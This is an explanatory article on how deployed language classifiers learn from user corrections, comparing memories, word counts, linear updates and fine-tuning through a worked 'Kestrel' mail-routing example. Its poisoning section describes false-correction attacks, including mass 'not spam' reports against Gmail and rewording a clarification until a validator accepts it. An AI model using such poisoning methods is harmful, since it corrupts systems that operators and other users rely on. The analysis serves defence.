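# Online learning from user corrections in language classifiers, and the risk of poisoning

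## How a deployed classifier receives and uses corrections

A language classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a list. The most familiar example is a spam filter, which has two labels. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting texts that people have already labelled and running a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its labels match the people's as closely as possible. Once deployed, the classifier labels new texts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, treats training and deployment as separate stages. In some classifiers the stages overlap, because the classifier keeps learning from its users after deployment.

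A classifier can label a whole document or a few words within a sentence. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a support team with a shared mailbox, where a classifier marks each incoming email with a label such as "Tech Failure" or "Wrong Mailbox". CitySpec, an assistant that turns city rules written in English into formal specifications, labels words within a sentence. In a rule that limits carbon monoxide inside buildings, it marks "indoor concentrations" as the rule's main object, "24 hours period" as the time and "buildings" as the location (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022, *An Intelligent Assistant for Converting City Requirements to Formal Specification*).

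Both kinds of system make mistakes once they are in use. The training data may be thin or out of date, or the business may have changed since. Suppose a software company routes its support mail with a classifier that labels each message "billing" or "outage", and then launches a product called Kestrel. The name is an unseen term, meaning that it appears nowhere in the classifier's training data. The first customer to use it writes, "No Kestrel since I renewed my plan on Monday." The classifier sends the message to billing because "renewed" and "plan" came up mostly in training messages about payments, but the product is down. The customer and the support worker who opens the mail can both change the label, and one of them changes it to "outage".

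### The correction loop

What happens next varies from system to system, but the order of events is much the same everywhere:

1. The router predicts "billing" for the Kestrel mail.
2. A user supplies a correction, meaning a label or explanation that replaces or completes the classifier's output. Here it is the single word "outage".
3. The system accepts or rejects the correction. In the simplest designs everything passes. Others use a validator, a check (often itself a classifier) that decides which corrections may go on to change the system.
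4. The system stores the accepted correction: the text, the new label and, in a careful design, who gave it and when.
5. The stored correction changes something, either the model's weights or a collection of past cases that the system consults when it predicts.
6. Another mail about Kestrel arrives, and this time the correction affects the label.

Lockhart and colleagues at JP Morgan simulated this loop. They split a set of labelled documents into ten chunks and trained a classifier on the first. For each later chunk, the classifier predicted the labels, a randomly chosen member of a small pool of simulated users labelled each document, and the classifier trained on the users' labels. Each document got only one user's label, as in the shared mailbox, where each mail goes to one member of staff. This rules out majority voting as a safeguard. The "outage" label on the Kestrel mail, for example,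 depends on one person's judgement because nobody else has looked at the mail.

*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) revisits a 1988 theoretical model in which a learner proposes a complete classifier, receives feedback only when that classifier is inadequate, and then revises it. The paper presents this as a better description of deployed systems than a steady stream of examples chosen without regard to the classifier. Under this kind of feedback, the router's file of corrections is a poor sample of the mail. In Kestrel's first week, the file would fill up with outages the router had missed, but it would contain none of the Kestrel invoices the router had labelled correctly, since nobody had a reason to touch them. A model trained only on that file could easily learn to treat the name "Kestrel" as a sign of an outage.

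### What users give back

A replacement label, like the one in the Kestrel case, is the most informative correction a user can give with a single click. The free mail filter POPFile can collect corrections without a separate click, by watching a mailbox and noting when the user moves a message to another folder. In CitySpec, the user types the name of the slot and its new contents, for instance "location all the buildings" where the system had found only "buildings".

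A clarification is a correction that the system asked for, usually because it could not identify a term. When CitySpec cannot find the time in a rule, it asks the user for it. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a classifier for a bank's trade-finance documents that asks more sparingly. It first compares a new document with labelled ones. If the category is still in doubt, a language model assesses the document, and if confidence is still low, the document goes to a human reviewer. Of 30,233 documents, 1,945 (6.4%) reached a reviewer. Whether the system requests a correction or the user volunteers it affects security as well as effort. A user who volunteers a correction chooses which of the classifier's outputs to change, whereas the system makes that choice when it asks for a clarification. However, someone who knows which inputs the system has trouble classifying can still write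 a document that triggers a question.

A thumbs-down usually gives a classifier less information than a corrected label. If the only labels are billing and outage, the two are equally informative, since a mail that is not about billing must be about an outage. In the bank's system, with 80 categories, a thumbs-down on one would leave 79. A thumbs-up confirms the existing label, and neither response includes an explanation. Free-text comments can contain too much information. A user may write that a mail is about an outage and also ask for shorter acknowledgements. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which deals with language models, therefore splits each message into components before deciding which should change the model's default behaviour, which should apply only under some condition, and which should have no such effect.

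Then there is silent behaviour, where the user gives no verdict and the system infers one from what the user does. Gmail's Priority Inbox ranks mail by the probability that the user will act on it, and it learns that probability from past actions. Winn, in *Learning as emails arrive*, a textbook section on a similar classifier, wants the model to learn from an email as soon as the user replies, or as soon as it becomes clear that no reply will come. Silent signals are plentiful. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that its suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and it trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept and which they reject. (That model completes code and is not a classifier, but the feedback is of the same kind.)

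A user's silence doesn't always mean agreement. In a second paper, *SURF*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) point out that a user who leaves a wrong label alone may be busy, lazy or no longer using the system. They model a user with "busyness" ε, who lets the classifier's label stand with probability ε regardless of what it is, and otherwise gives an honest opinion. As a made-up example, suppose the router labels 100 mails and gets 20 wrong, and its users never err but are busy half the time. They correct 10 of the 20. Of the 90 mails they leave alone, 10 are wrong, and if the system counts silence as agreement, it will train on those 10 as though someone had checked them. This teaches the router to repeat its own errors.

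### When a correction takes effect, and where it is kept

When a deployed classifier makes a mistake, the operator can ignore it, queue the correction for the next retraining, or update the model immediately (Grassi, 2026, *OCRR*). The last option is online learning, which means updating a deployed model as examples arrive, one at a time or in small batches.

Periodic retraining is slower but gives people time to look at the data first. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts users' comments on SAP software. Two human coders keep checking its labels against a written codebook, and the developers retrain it in batches on the results. The training set had grown to 8,757 hand-labelled comments by the time of writing. In a regulated business, approval can add to the delay. Tian and colleagues report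 that retraining a model at a bank triggers a governance review, with sign-off from risk and legal staff, that can take weeks even for a minor change. Elsewhere, periodic retraining has become much faster. Cursor says it turns user interactions into a new version of its larger coding model about every five hours.

A system can apply a correction immediately, without changing the model's weights, by keeping a feedback memory, a store of past corrections that it consults at prediction time. The bank's classifier stores each correction as another labelled document to compare new ones with, and weights its vote by how wrong the system had been. Tian and colleagues compute a margin *m*, the right category's share of the vote minus its strongest rival's, and set the new entry's weight to exp(−*m*/0.1), limited to between 0.1 and 10. If the right category had trailed by 0.2, the correction gets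 a weight of about 7.4, roughly fifty times the 0.14 given to an entry that confirms a category already leading by 0.2.

This is desirable for Kestrel, but a saboteur would want it too. The cap of 10 is meant to stop one confidently wrong correction from dominating the vote, and old entries lose influence as new ones arrive. The approach raised macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare and common categories equally, from 0.62 to 0.85 on the bank's documents. The documents are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The bank also gave up some oversight, because a governance review is meant to catch bad changes to a model's behaviour, and a memory can change that behaviour without any new weights to review.

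A system that stores corrections in a memory can delay applying them. The system in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) collects free-text comments, periodically has a language model turn a batch of them into short factual statements, and then adds those statements to a knowledge base.

Grassi compared memory-based classifiers with ones that update their weights, using Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. He initially hid ten categories from each system, then fed in questions from those ten and supplied the true label whenever the system got one wrong. His own design, a memory that never deletes anything, ended at 88.7% accuracy on the ten new categories and 95.4% on the old ones. A simple linear classifier that adjusted its weights a little after each correction reached 54.4% and 92.8%. Another weight-updating classifier reached 86.7%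 on the new categories but ended at 0% on the old ones.

Grassi's results appear to strongly favor memory, but he was a lone author testing his own system, and his simulated users never gave a wrong label, by mistake or maliciously. Keeping corrections outside the weights also protects old knowledge only as long as the old examples stay in the store. In his tests, a memory limited to the latest 100 entries scored 98.8% on the new categories and 1.4% on the old.

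The remaining choice is the scope of an accepted correction, meaning the set of inputs and users to which it applies. According to *Searching Personal Collections* (2024), Priority Inbox adds together a global model trained on all users and a personal model for each user. It also adjusts each user's threshold for counting a message as important. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explains that the system is personalized because importance varies so much from person to person. Personalization also means that one user's unusual habits do little harm to other users' inboxes.

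CitySpec keeps a user's clarification in temporary memory for that user's session. After the user signs out, the clarification is validated and, if it passes, enters the next periodic update of the shared model. For the mail router, personal learning would be nearly useless, because whether "Outage" is the right desk for a message doesn't depend on who opens it. A colleague who receives the next Kestrel mail should benefit from the first correction, but will also inherit the error if that correction was wrong.

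### Mistakes, poisoning and evasion

Suppose a tired support worker mistakenly marks a request for a Kestrel refund as "outage". If the system accepts this label, the router gets slightly worse.

Someone might mark fifty refund requests as "outage" to get them misrouted. This is poisoning, which means deliberately supplying training examples or feedback to make a model worse or steer it. Poisoning changes the system, so it also affects mail from other people.

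Evasion misleads a classifier without changing it. Suppose a customer disputing a bill has noticed that the outage team answers faster, so she adds words like "server" and "crashed" to her complaint. The router sends her message to the wrong queue, but it sends the next honest billing complaint to the right one because her message did not change the router.

Gmail has faced both evasion and poisoning attacks. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes a spammer who tried to evade the filter by hiding a list of reputable domains in a part of the message that Gmail did not display, hoping the filter would treat the message as legitimate. He also describes spammers who tried to poison the filter with false corrections, reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam" in at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figure for how far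 any of these attempts moved the filter.

In the NIST vocabulary of Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning happens during training and requires control over some of the training data, while evasion happens after deployment. This distinction by timing is less helpful for a classifier that learns from its users, because every user with a correction button controls a little of the training data after deployment. An attack can also combine the two. In *CitySpec with Shield*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) worry that an attacker could keep rewording a false clarification until the validator accepts it. Fooling the validator is evasion, and the accepted clarification then poisons the main model's training data.

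An operator can't easily tell these cases apart, because a tired worker's slip and the first of fifty malicious labels leave the same entry in the log. Some cases fall in between, such as the staff Lockhart and colleagues mention who resent automation and mislabel in protest. The true correction of the Kestrel mail also looks suspicious, since it contradicts a classifier that is usually right. A system that rejected all corrections contradicting its predictions would be safe from many attacks, but it would never learn from corrections like this one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), who developed their account of such attacks partly by studying the spam filter SpamBayes, wrote that machine learning's adaptability "is also a vulnerability".

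## How a classifier memorises a term it has never seen

When a support worker changes the label on "No Kestrel since I renewed my plan on Monday" from "billing" to "outage", the correction applies to the whole mail and doesn't show which of the nine words caused the mistake. A person would suspect "Kestrel", since the other eight are ordinary. The classifier's learning mechanism determines how much of the correction goes to each word, and so how quickly the router learns the new name and what else it learns with it. The four common mechanisms are looking up past corrections, counting words, adjusting the weights of a linear classifier, and fine-tuning a neural network. The Kestrel figures below are made-up inputs to published formulas.

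### Looking up past corrections

The simplest mechanism is a feedback memory with exact lookup. If the router looks up the whole mail, one correction helps only when an identical mail arrives. If it looks up the single word "Kestrel", one correction sends every later mail containing that word to the outage team, including requests for refunds. Single-word lookup also requires somebody to pick out the word. CitySpec's users do this when they type the contents of a slot, but a support worker who changes a label does not. Exact lookup also misses misspellings such as "Kestral".

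A looser lookup returns the most similar past mail. The usual method turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each mail's vector has a 1 for every word the mail contains. "Kestrel has been down since Monday" has six words and shares three with the nine-word corrected mail, so the cosine is 3/√(9 × 6), or 0.41. "No invoice since I renewed my plan on Monday" shares eight of its nine words, so its cosine is 0.89. A router that accepted any match above 0.85 would therefore apply the "outage" label to the mail about the missing invoice and not to the one about the second outage.

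Newer systems compute the vectors with a neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. This should help with the invoice, though the network's training may have ended before the product existed.

### FBNet and later feedback memories

*Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early neural system of this kind, FBNet, and presents it as the first to reuse a memory of user feedback to improve a neural model's later output. FBNet repairs plans rather than classifying text. The plans come from proScript, a language model that writes the steps for reaching an everyday goal and whose weights stay fixed. Asked how to "see an alligator", proScript produced a plan in which driving to the zoo and getting in the car could happen in either order. The user replied, "Get in a car before driving." A separate network, the corrector, turns this general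 remark into a specific edit to the plan, and the memory stores the remark under the faulty plan. When proScript writes a new plan, FBNet searches the memory for a stored plan with a similarity of at least 0.9. If there is one, the corrector receives the old remark along with the new plan.

The design depends on the assumption that similar mistakes call for the same remark. To get remarks general enough to reuse, Tandon and colleagues asked crowdworkers how they would explain the error to a five-year-old.

 

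Tandon and colleagues trained the corrector on 843 examples and tested it on 545. Given the right remark, it produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, against 3.5% for a network of the same kind trained without remarks. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it counts a correct edit in different words as a failure. The researchers looked at 50 failed edits, judged about 32% of the cases correct, and concluded that the true accuracy was about 70%. That seems too high because, if the 32% is a share of the failures, as the sampling implies, it adds about 20 percentage points to the 38%, rather than 32.

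The test of the memory was much smaller, using 72 of the test plans that the researchers had reworded, usually by swapping in something analogous, such as a train for a bus. On these plans, FBNet got 16.7% of the edits exactly right using recalled remarks, 6.9% with no remark, and 22.2% when given the right remark directly. The gain from memory is about ten percentage points (the paper's abstract puts it at up to seven), or about seven more correct edits. The researchers had also made sure that a similar past case existed, which ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee. Retrieving the wrong correction can be worse than retrieving none, since in a separate test with irrelevant remarks the corrector's score fell to 3%, slightly below its score with no remarks.

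Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, removed the trained corrector. Their system stores the user's remark alongside the question that GPT-3, a large language model, misinterpreted. When a similar question arrives, the system adds the remark to the prompt. GPT-3 also outputs its interpretation of each question, so a user who doesn't know the answer can still correct the interpretation. Madaan and colleagues report substantial gains in accuracy on four tasks, all with simulated users.

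If the mail router worked this way, the support worker could write "Kestrel is our new product" instead of choosing a label. That statement applies to refund requests as well as outages, so a language model that read it could still send a refund request about Kestrel to billing. A stored "outage" label does not help the model do this.

In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), stored facts from the user extend or override what the model would otherwise assume. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) uses stored material to change its model's internal activations instead of the prompt. It is a project by one researcher working with an AI model.

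### Counting words

A count-based classifier records how many mails with each label contained each word. SpamBayes works this way, and the classifier in Lockhart and colleagues' simulation also learns from counts. When the router receives the Kestrel correction, it adds one to the outage count of every word in the mail.

Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, explains how to turn the counts into a score for each word. His two classes are spam and legitimate mail, but the method works equally well for outages and billing. Let *b* be the share of outage mails that contain the word, and *g* the share of billing mails that contain it. The raw score is

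*p* = *b* / (*b* + *g*)

If the two classes are equally large, *p* is the fraction of the mails containing the word that were outages. The raw score is unreliable for rare words. After a single outage mail, "Kestrel" would have *p* = 1, as though every future mail about the product were certain to report an outage. In a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Robinson (2002) noted that existing filters gave unknown words a fixed score, 0.4 in one case and 0.5 in another. He wanted a method that would also handle "almost unknown" words. His solution was to blend the raw score with a prior guess:

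*f* = (*s*·*x* + *n*·*p*) / (*s* + *n*)

Here *f* is the smoothed score, *n* is the number of training mails that contain the word, *x* is the score assumed for a word with no history, and *s* is the strength of that assumption. In effect, the formula adds *s* imaginary mails to the word's record and counts a fraction *x* of them as outages. Robinson suggests starting with *s* = 1 and *x* = 0.5 and tuning both by experiment.

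With those values, "Kestrel" starts at 0.5. One "outage" correction moves it to (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, a second to 0.83 and a third to 0.875. "Invoice", which has appeared in 100 billing mails and no outage mails, starts at 0.005. If the classes stay equally large, three "outage" corrections raise it only to 3.5/104, or about 0.03. It would need 100 corrections to reach 0.5, and 301 to reach the 0.75 that "Kestrel" reached after one.

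The difference follows from the formula. With equal classes, one more outage mail raises a word's score by (1 − *f*)/(*s* + *n* + 1). That adds 0.5/2, or 0.25, for "Kestrel" and 0.995/102, or just under 0.01, for "invoice". A count-based classifier learns new terms fast because it has no earlier counts for them to outweigh the first evidence, so a handful of corrections can have a large effect, whether they are true or false. A larger *s* slows learning from true and false corrections equally. With *s* = 10, three corrections would bring "Kestrel" only to 0.62.

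Learning the word quickly doesn't always change the label quickly, because the other words in the mail still count. Suppose "renewed" and "plan" each stay at 0.2, and the remaining words are neutral enough for the router to ignore. Robinson's rule for combining word scores then gives the original Kestrel mail 0.30 after one correction and 0.41 after three, and the mail doesn't pass 0.5 until the eighth. A mail in which "Kestrel" was the only informative word would pass 0.5 after the first correction.

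Counting also mostly limits a correction's effects to the words in the corrected mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues observe in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that adding a word to a training mail doesn't change the score of any other word, and they use this to design attacks. The Kestrel correction moves "renewed" and "plan" towards "outage" because they were in the same mail, but only slightly, because both have been counted many times before. The drawback is that the classifier treats "Kestrels" and "Kestral" as separate words, so both stay at 0.5.

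### Adjusting a linear classifier

A linear classifier keeps a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a mail. For the router, a positive total means "outage" and a negative total means "billing". *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) analysed a way of updating the weights after each labelled example.

Write **w** for the list of weights and **x** for the mail, with a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for every other word. Let *y* be the correct label, +1 for "outage" and −1 for "billing". The margin is *y*(**w**·**x**), which is positive when the classifier is right. The algorithm aims for a margin of at least 1, and any shortfall is the loss:

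loss = max(0, 1 − *y*(**w**·**x**))

If the loss is zero, the weights stay as they are, which is the "passive" part. Otherwise the algorithm makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the margin up to exactly 1:

**w** ← **w** + *τ*·*y*·**x**, where *τ* = loss / ‖**x**‖²

When the features are ones and zeros, ‖**x**‖² is the number of active words, meaning words in the mail that the classifier uses. Suppose the router ignores words like "my" and "since", leaving "Kestrel", "renewed", "plan" and "Monday". Their weights are 0, −0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, for a total of −1. The correct label is +1, so the margin is −1, the loss is 2 and *τ* is 2/4, or 0.5. All four weights rise by 0.5, which brings the total to +1, so the router classifies the mail correctly after one correction.

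However, "Kestrel" received only a quarter of the change. "Monday" now has a weight of 0.6, so it is stronger evidence of an outage than "Kestrel" at 0.5. A mail that says "I renewed on Monday" used to total −0.5 and now totals +0.5, so it goes to the outage team. Counting would have protected "renewed" and "Monday" because of their long records, but the passive-aggressive update doesn't depend on how often a word has appeared. The new term still has an advantage because it starts at zero, with no opposing weight to overcome, but part of the correction goes to established words.

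The result is worse if the classifier's vocabulary is fixed, because then "Kestrel" has no weight to change. The whole correction goes to the other three words, whose weights rise by 0.67 each, and the router learns nothing about the product. Gmail's Priority Inbox avoids this by searching for recent terms before it trains (Aberdeen et al.).

Crammer and colleagues warn that a single mislabelled example can cause several later mistakes, and offer two gentler versions of the update. Both use a setting *C*, with smaller values making the update more cautious. PA-I caps *τ* at *C*, and PA-II uses *τ* = loss/(‖**x**‖² + 1/(2*C*)). For the Kestrel mail, PA-II with *C* = 1 gives a new total of 0.78, so one correction is still enough. With *C* = 0.1, the total rises only to −0.11, and the mail stays in billing until someone corrects it again.

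Priority Inbox uses a variant of PA-II and varies *C* from message to message. A manual correction gets a higher value than a signal inferred from behaviour, so it moves the model further. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the error rate was 45% with the shared model alone, 38% with personal models added, and 31% with personal thresholds as well. Results from a deployed system are rare in this field, but these compare degrees of personalisation and don't isolate the effect of the update rule. Aberdeen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is biased towards the system's errors.

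### Giving rare words more of the correction

A classifier can reduce the damage an update does to established words by tracking how certain each weight is. *Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification for Text Categorization* (Crammer, Dredze and Pereira, 2012) illustrates this with a negative review: "I liked this author, but found the book dull." "Liked" is common and has a well-estimated positive weight, while "dull" is rare and has appeared in few training examples. If the classifier labels the review positive, an ordinary update lowers both weights equally, although the weight for "dull" is more likely to be wrong. Confidence-weighted learning lowers the weight for "dull" a lot and the weight for "liked" only a little.

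Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze, in *Adaptive Regularization of Weight Vectors*, give a version called AROW that is easy to work through. In its simplified form, each word *i* has an uncertainty *v*ᵢ, which starts at 1 and shrinks as training examples containing the word change the weights. For a mail made of ones and zeros, each active word's weight changes by

*y*·*v*ᵢ·loss / (*V* + *r*)

where *V* is the sum of the uncertainties of the mail's active words and *r* is a setting that makes the update more cautious as it grows. Suppose "Kestrel" has an uncertainty of 1, the three familiar words have 0.1 each, and *r* is 0.7. The loss is 2 as before, and *V* + *r* is also 2, so "Kestrel" rises by 1 and each of the others by only 0.1.

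| Word | Weight before | After the passive-aggressive update | After the AROW update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| renewed | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| plan | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Monday | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Both updates correct the mail's classification, but under AROW "I renewed on Monday" stays in billing with a total of −0.3. AROW also restores the asymmetry between new and established terms that word counts have, so the earliest evidence about a new term moves its weight the most. The first correction halves the uncertainty of "Kestrel", so a second correction of the same mail would add only about 0.24 to the term's weight.

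A large first step is risky if the earliest evidence is wrong. Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze note that the original confidence-weighted method forces the classifier to fit each new example and then increases its confidence in the weights, even when the label was false. AROW relaxes the requirement to fit. They compared four algorithms on text and handwritten digits, ranking them from 1 (best) to 4 on each dataset. With no added errors, AROW's average rank was 1.51, the confidence-weighted method's was 1.63 and the passive-aggressive algorithm's was 2.95. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the average ranks were 1.25, 2.76 and 2.08, in the same order. A classifier can therefore favour rare words without being fragile, at least when the errors are random. The experiment did not test errors concentrated on one new word, where the large first step would matter most.

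### Fine-tuning a neural network

Most neural language classifiers represent a word with one or more vectors rather than a single weight. They split the text into pieces from a fixed list, which usually contains whole common words and fragments of rarer ones, so "Kestrel" might become "Kes" and "trel". Each piece has its own vector. The network's layers combine these vectors, taking account of the surrounding text, into a representation of the whole mail, and a final layer turns that representation into a probability for each label.

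The network therefore always has some representation of an unseen name, without anyone adding an entry for it. The pieces may carry little useful information, but the context helps, since "No Kestrel since" suggests that something is missing. If developers first trained the network on general text, it has probably processed many sentences about kestrels, which are small falcons, and may wrongly associate the name with birds. The first correction then does have to overcome some of these associations, even though the name is new to the router's training data.

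Fine-tuning means continuing to train the network from its existing weights. The developers mix the corrected emails with old ones, because training on the corrections alone can erase earlier learning. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

Mixing in old mail dilutes the corrections. Suppose there are 10,000 old mails and three Kestrel corrections, and the program uses batches of 32. One pass through the data takes 313 batches. At most three of them contain a Kestrel correction, and even those are mostly old mail. Three corrections may therefore have no visible effect after one pass, so developers make more passes or include extra copies of the new examples. The effect can't be given as a fixed figure, like the 0.75 that Robinson's formula gives after one correction, because it depends on the network,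 the step size and the mix of data. As an example of how much repetition training can involve, FBNet's corrector was trained for 5,000 steps of eight examples each on a set of 843, so each example came up about 47 times.

In return, the network can apply what it learns beyond the exact word. "Kestral" may share a piece with "Kestrel", and a mail that describes the same fault in different words may have a similar representation. But this overlap can also change the label of a mail that has nothing to do with the product. Tandon and colleagues give the unpredictable effect of extra training data as one reason to avoid retraining. Madaan and colleagues similarly object to model editing, which alters a network's weights to fix particular answers. They cite earlier work that found uncontrolled changes outside the intended scope. Both groups were arguing for memories as an alternative, and neither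 *Learning to Repair* nor *MemPrompt* sets out to measure how much retraining on corrections would change a network's other answers.

### Speed, reach and deletion

The mechanisms also differ in how easily an operator can undo a correction. Deleting an entry from a memory removes its effect at once. Word counts are sums, so an operator who has kept the corrected mail can subtract its words, even after more mail has arrived, and get exactly the scores that the remaining mail would have produced.

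Subtracting a false correction's update from a linear classifier doesn't fully undo it once other corrections have followed. The size of each update depends on the weights at the time, so a false Kestrel correction also affects how far later corrections move the classifier. To remove its effect completely, the operator must restore a copy saved before the false correction and replay the later ones without it. A fine-tuned network requires the same procedure, except that the replay is a new training run.

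| Mechanism | Corrections needed for "Kestrel" | Reach beyond the exact string | Ease of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, exact match | One | None | Easy: delete the entry |
| Memory, similarity match | One, if later mails are similar enough | Similar mails, whether or not they mention Kestrel | Easy: delete the entry |
| Word counts | One gives a score of 0.75; more if other words in the mail point to billing | None for variant spellings; slight shifts in the mail's other words | Easy if the operator kept the mail: subtract its counts |
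| Online linear update | Often one; more with cautious settings | None for variant spellings; the mail's other words move, much less if the update favours rare words | Harder: restore an earlier copy and replay later corrections |
| Fine-tuning on old and new data | No fixed number; usually repeated training on each | Variant spellings, similar phrasing and sometimes unrelated mails | Hardest: retrain from an earlier copy |

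A system can use more than one of these mechanisms, as CitySpec does with its session memory and shared model.

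## What a learned correction does to later predictions

After a support worker changes the Kestrel mail's label to "outage", three tests can show what the router has learned. Retention means that it now labels the same mail correctly. Generalisation means that it also correctly labels new sentences containing "Kestrel". Locality means that no other predictions have changed. Unintended changes to other predictions are called collateral change.

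These tests come from model editing, where engineers alter a language model's weights to replace particular facts. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) defines them formally. If *f* is the model before an edit and *f*′ the model after it, then:

- retention, which the paper calls reliability, is the share of edited inputs *x* for which *f*′(*x*) is the new answer
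- generalisation is the share of other inputs within the edit's scope for which *f*′ also gives the new answer
- locality is the share of inputs outside the scope for which *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

The definition of generalisation needs adjusting for a classifier. Different wordings of a factual question have the same answer, but mails about Kestrel don't all belong in the same queue, so each prediction has to be compared with that mail's own correct label. Locality compares the new model's predictions with the old model's, not with the correct labels, so a correction that also fixes an unrelated error lowers the locality score.

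The passive-aggressive update from the Kestrel example has mixed results on these tests. It raised the weights of "Kestrel", "renewed", "plan" and "Monday" by 0.5 each, enough to correct the mail, so it passes the retention test. "My Kestrel plan won't open" goes from −0.5 to +0.5 and now correctly reaches the outage team. But if "refund" has a weight of −0.4, "Refund my Kestrel plan" goes from −0.9 to +0.1, and a request that the router used to handle correctly goes to the wrong team. "I renewed on Monday", which doesn't mention Kestrel, also changes queue. Testing only new reports of Kestrel outages would miss both changes.

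### How CitySpec learns from a clarification

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CitySpec*, describe a system that has to learn new terms all the time, because every city has its own street names and its own things to regulate. CitySpec sorts the phrases of a rule into five labels. In one example, a user wants to limit the number of taxis during the morning school run:

| Label | What it marks | Phrase in the taxi rule |
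|---|---|---|
| Entity | The rule's main object | "the number" |
| Quantifier | The scope of the entity | "taxi" |
| Location | Where the rule applies | "within 200 meters of all the schools" |
| Time | When the rule applies | "between 7 am to 8 am" |
| Condition | The limit on the entity | "10" |

The user's first version had no location. CitySpec asked for one, and the user supplied the phrase about schools.

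A temporary cache holds this clarification for the session. In the demonstration by Chen and colleagues, the cache returned its stored answers when the user entered the same requirement again. The later version can also reuse a stored phrase, such as "within 100 meters of the Vanderbilt campus", when it appears in another requirement. Matching phrases allows some generalisation, which matching whole requirements does not, but retention is no longer perfect.

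CitySpec later makes the learning permanent by adding the clarifications that pass its checks to the original training data and updating the weights through back-propagation. This standard procedure works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts that weight accordingly.

Much of that training data is artificial. Chen and colleagues collected over 1,500 real rules from more than 100 cities, but this was too few to train a good model, so they extracted 3,061 phrases and 336 sentence patterns with blanks for the five labels, and generated new rules by filling the blanks. With BERT, a neural network already trained on general text, this raised whole-sentence accuracy, the share of real rules in which the model labels every word correctly, from 59.02% to 86.64%.

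### Moving to a new city

To test adaptation, Chen and colleagues trained CitySpec on the vocabulary of every city but one, then tested it on sentences generated from the held-out city's vocabulary. Next, they passed the held-out terms through the validator, fine-tuned the model on the enlarged vocabulary and tested it again. They did this with BERT and with BiLSTM+CRF, a network that processes each sentence in both directions and then picks the most plausible sequence of labels.

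| City | New terms | BiLSTM+CRF, before and after | BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 31 | 48.0% → 84.8% | 46.4% → 80.7% |
| Changsha | 23 | 61.2% → 83.2% | 58.0% → 88.4% |
| Charlottesville | 53 | 65.6% → 89.3% | 73.2% → 87.1% |
| Jacksonville | 22 | 35.2% → 88.8% | 56.4% → 83.2% |

Whole-sentence accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 14 to 54 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the exercise with four topics, such as noise control and security, the gains ranged from about 30 to 66 points. One of the paper's headline figures, a rise in F1 from 62.93% to 93.95% for the security topic, is misleading because it compares BiLSTM+CRF before the update with BERT after it. F1 actually rose from 62.93% to 92.34% for BiLSTM+CRF and from 77.50% to 93.95% for BERT.

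These results are good evidence that CitySpec can learn a list of new terms, but weaker evidence about user corrections. The terms came from the researchers' own collection of city documents, so nobody had to notice an error and type a clarification. The whole list was also added in one update. Seattle's 31 terms together added about 37 points with BiLSTM+CRF, but that total doesn't show what one clarification would have done, or how many training sentences each term needed.

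The test sentences are also easier than real ones because the researchers generated them from the vocabulary they had just injected. The test checks whether the model can recognise a term it was trained on when the term appears in an artificial sentence, which requires retaining the term but only limited generalisation. A Seattle official writing a new rule might use a different sentence structure, or a local name missing from the list.

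Whole-sentence accuracy is a strict measure. Chen and colleagues point out that it counts a rule as wrong if the model marks "residential district" where the answer key has "the residential district". Some of the 15% to 19% of Seattle sentences that still failed after the update may have been good enough to use.

The experiment did not test locality, and neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 paper reports how the adapted model did on the other cities' rules. I expect a small list of terms to do little damage when the old vocabulary stays in the training data, but the researchers could have checked this easily by running the other cities' sentences through the original and adapted models and counting the labels that changed.

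### The "SoC" episode

In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about individual terms. They had 18 people try CitySpec and each write three requirements about their own field. One participant, who had studied electronic engineering, wrote about circuits and systems-on-chip, or "SoC". CitySpec didn't recognise "SoC" or "circuit" at first. The researchers write that "after only a few turns of validated user clarification" it had memorised the terms and labelled them correctly in similar cases.

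This is the closest example in the CitySpec papers to the Kestrel story, in which a few corrections from one user teach a system a new name. But it is an anecdote about one participant, and the paper doesn't include the sentences or the number of turns. If the participant wrote three requirements, as instructed, the memory could have helped with at most the last two.

It is also unclear whether the correction changed the model's weights. The cache alone could have produced this result by returning the participant's own answer later in the same session, in which case the next engineer would have to explain "SoC" again. The word "validated" suggests permanent learning, since the validator runs just before the weights change, but the paper doesn't report an update during the session.

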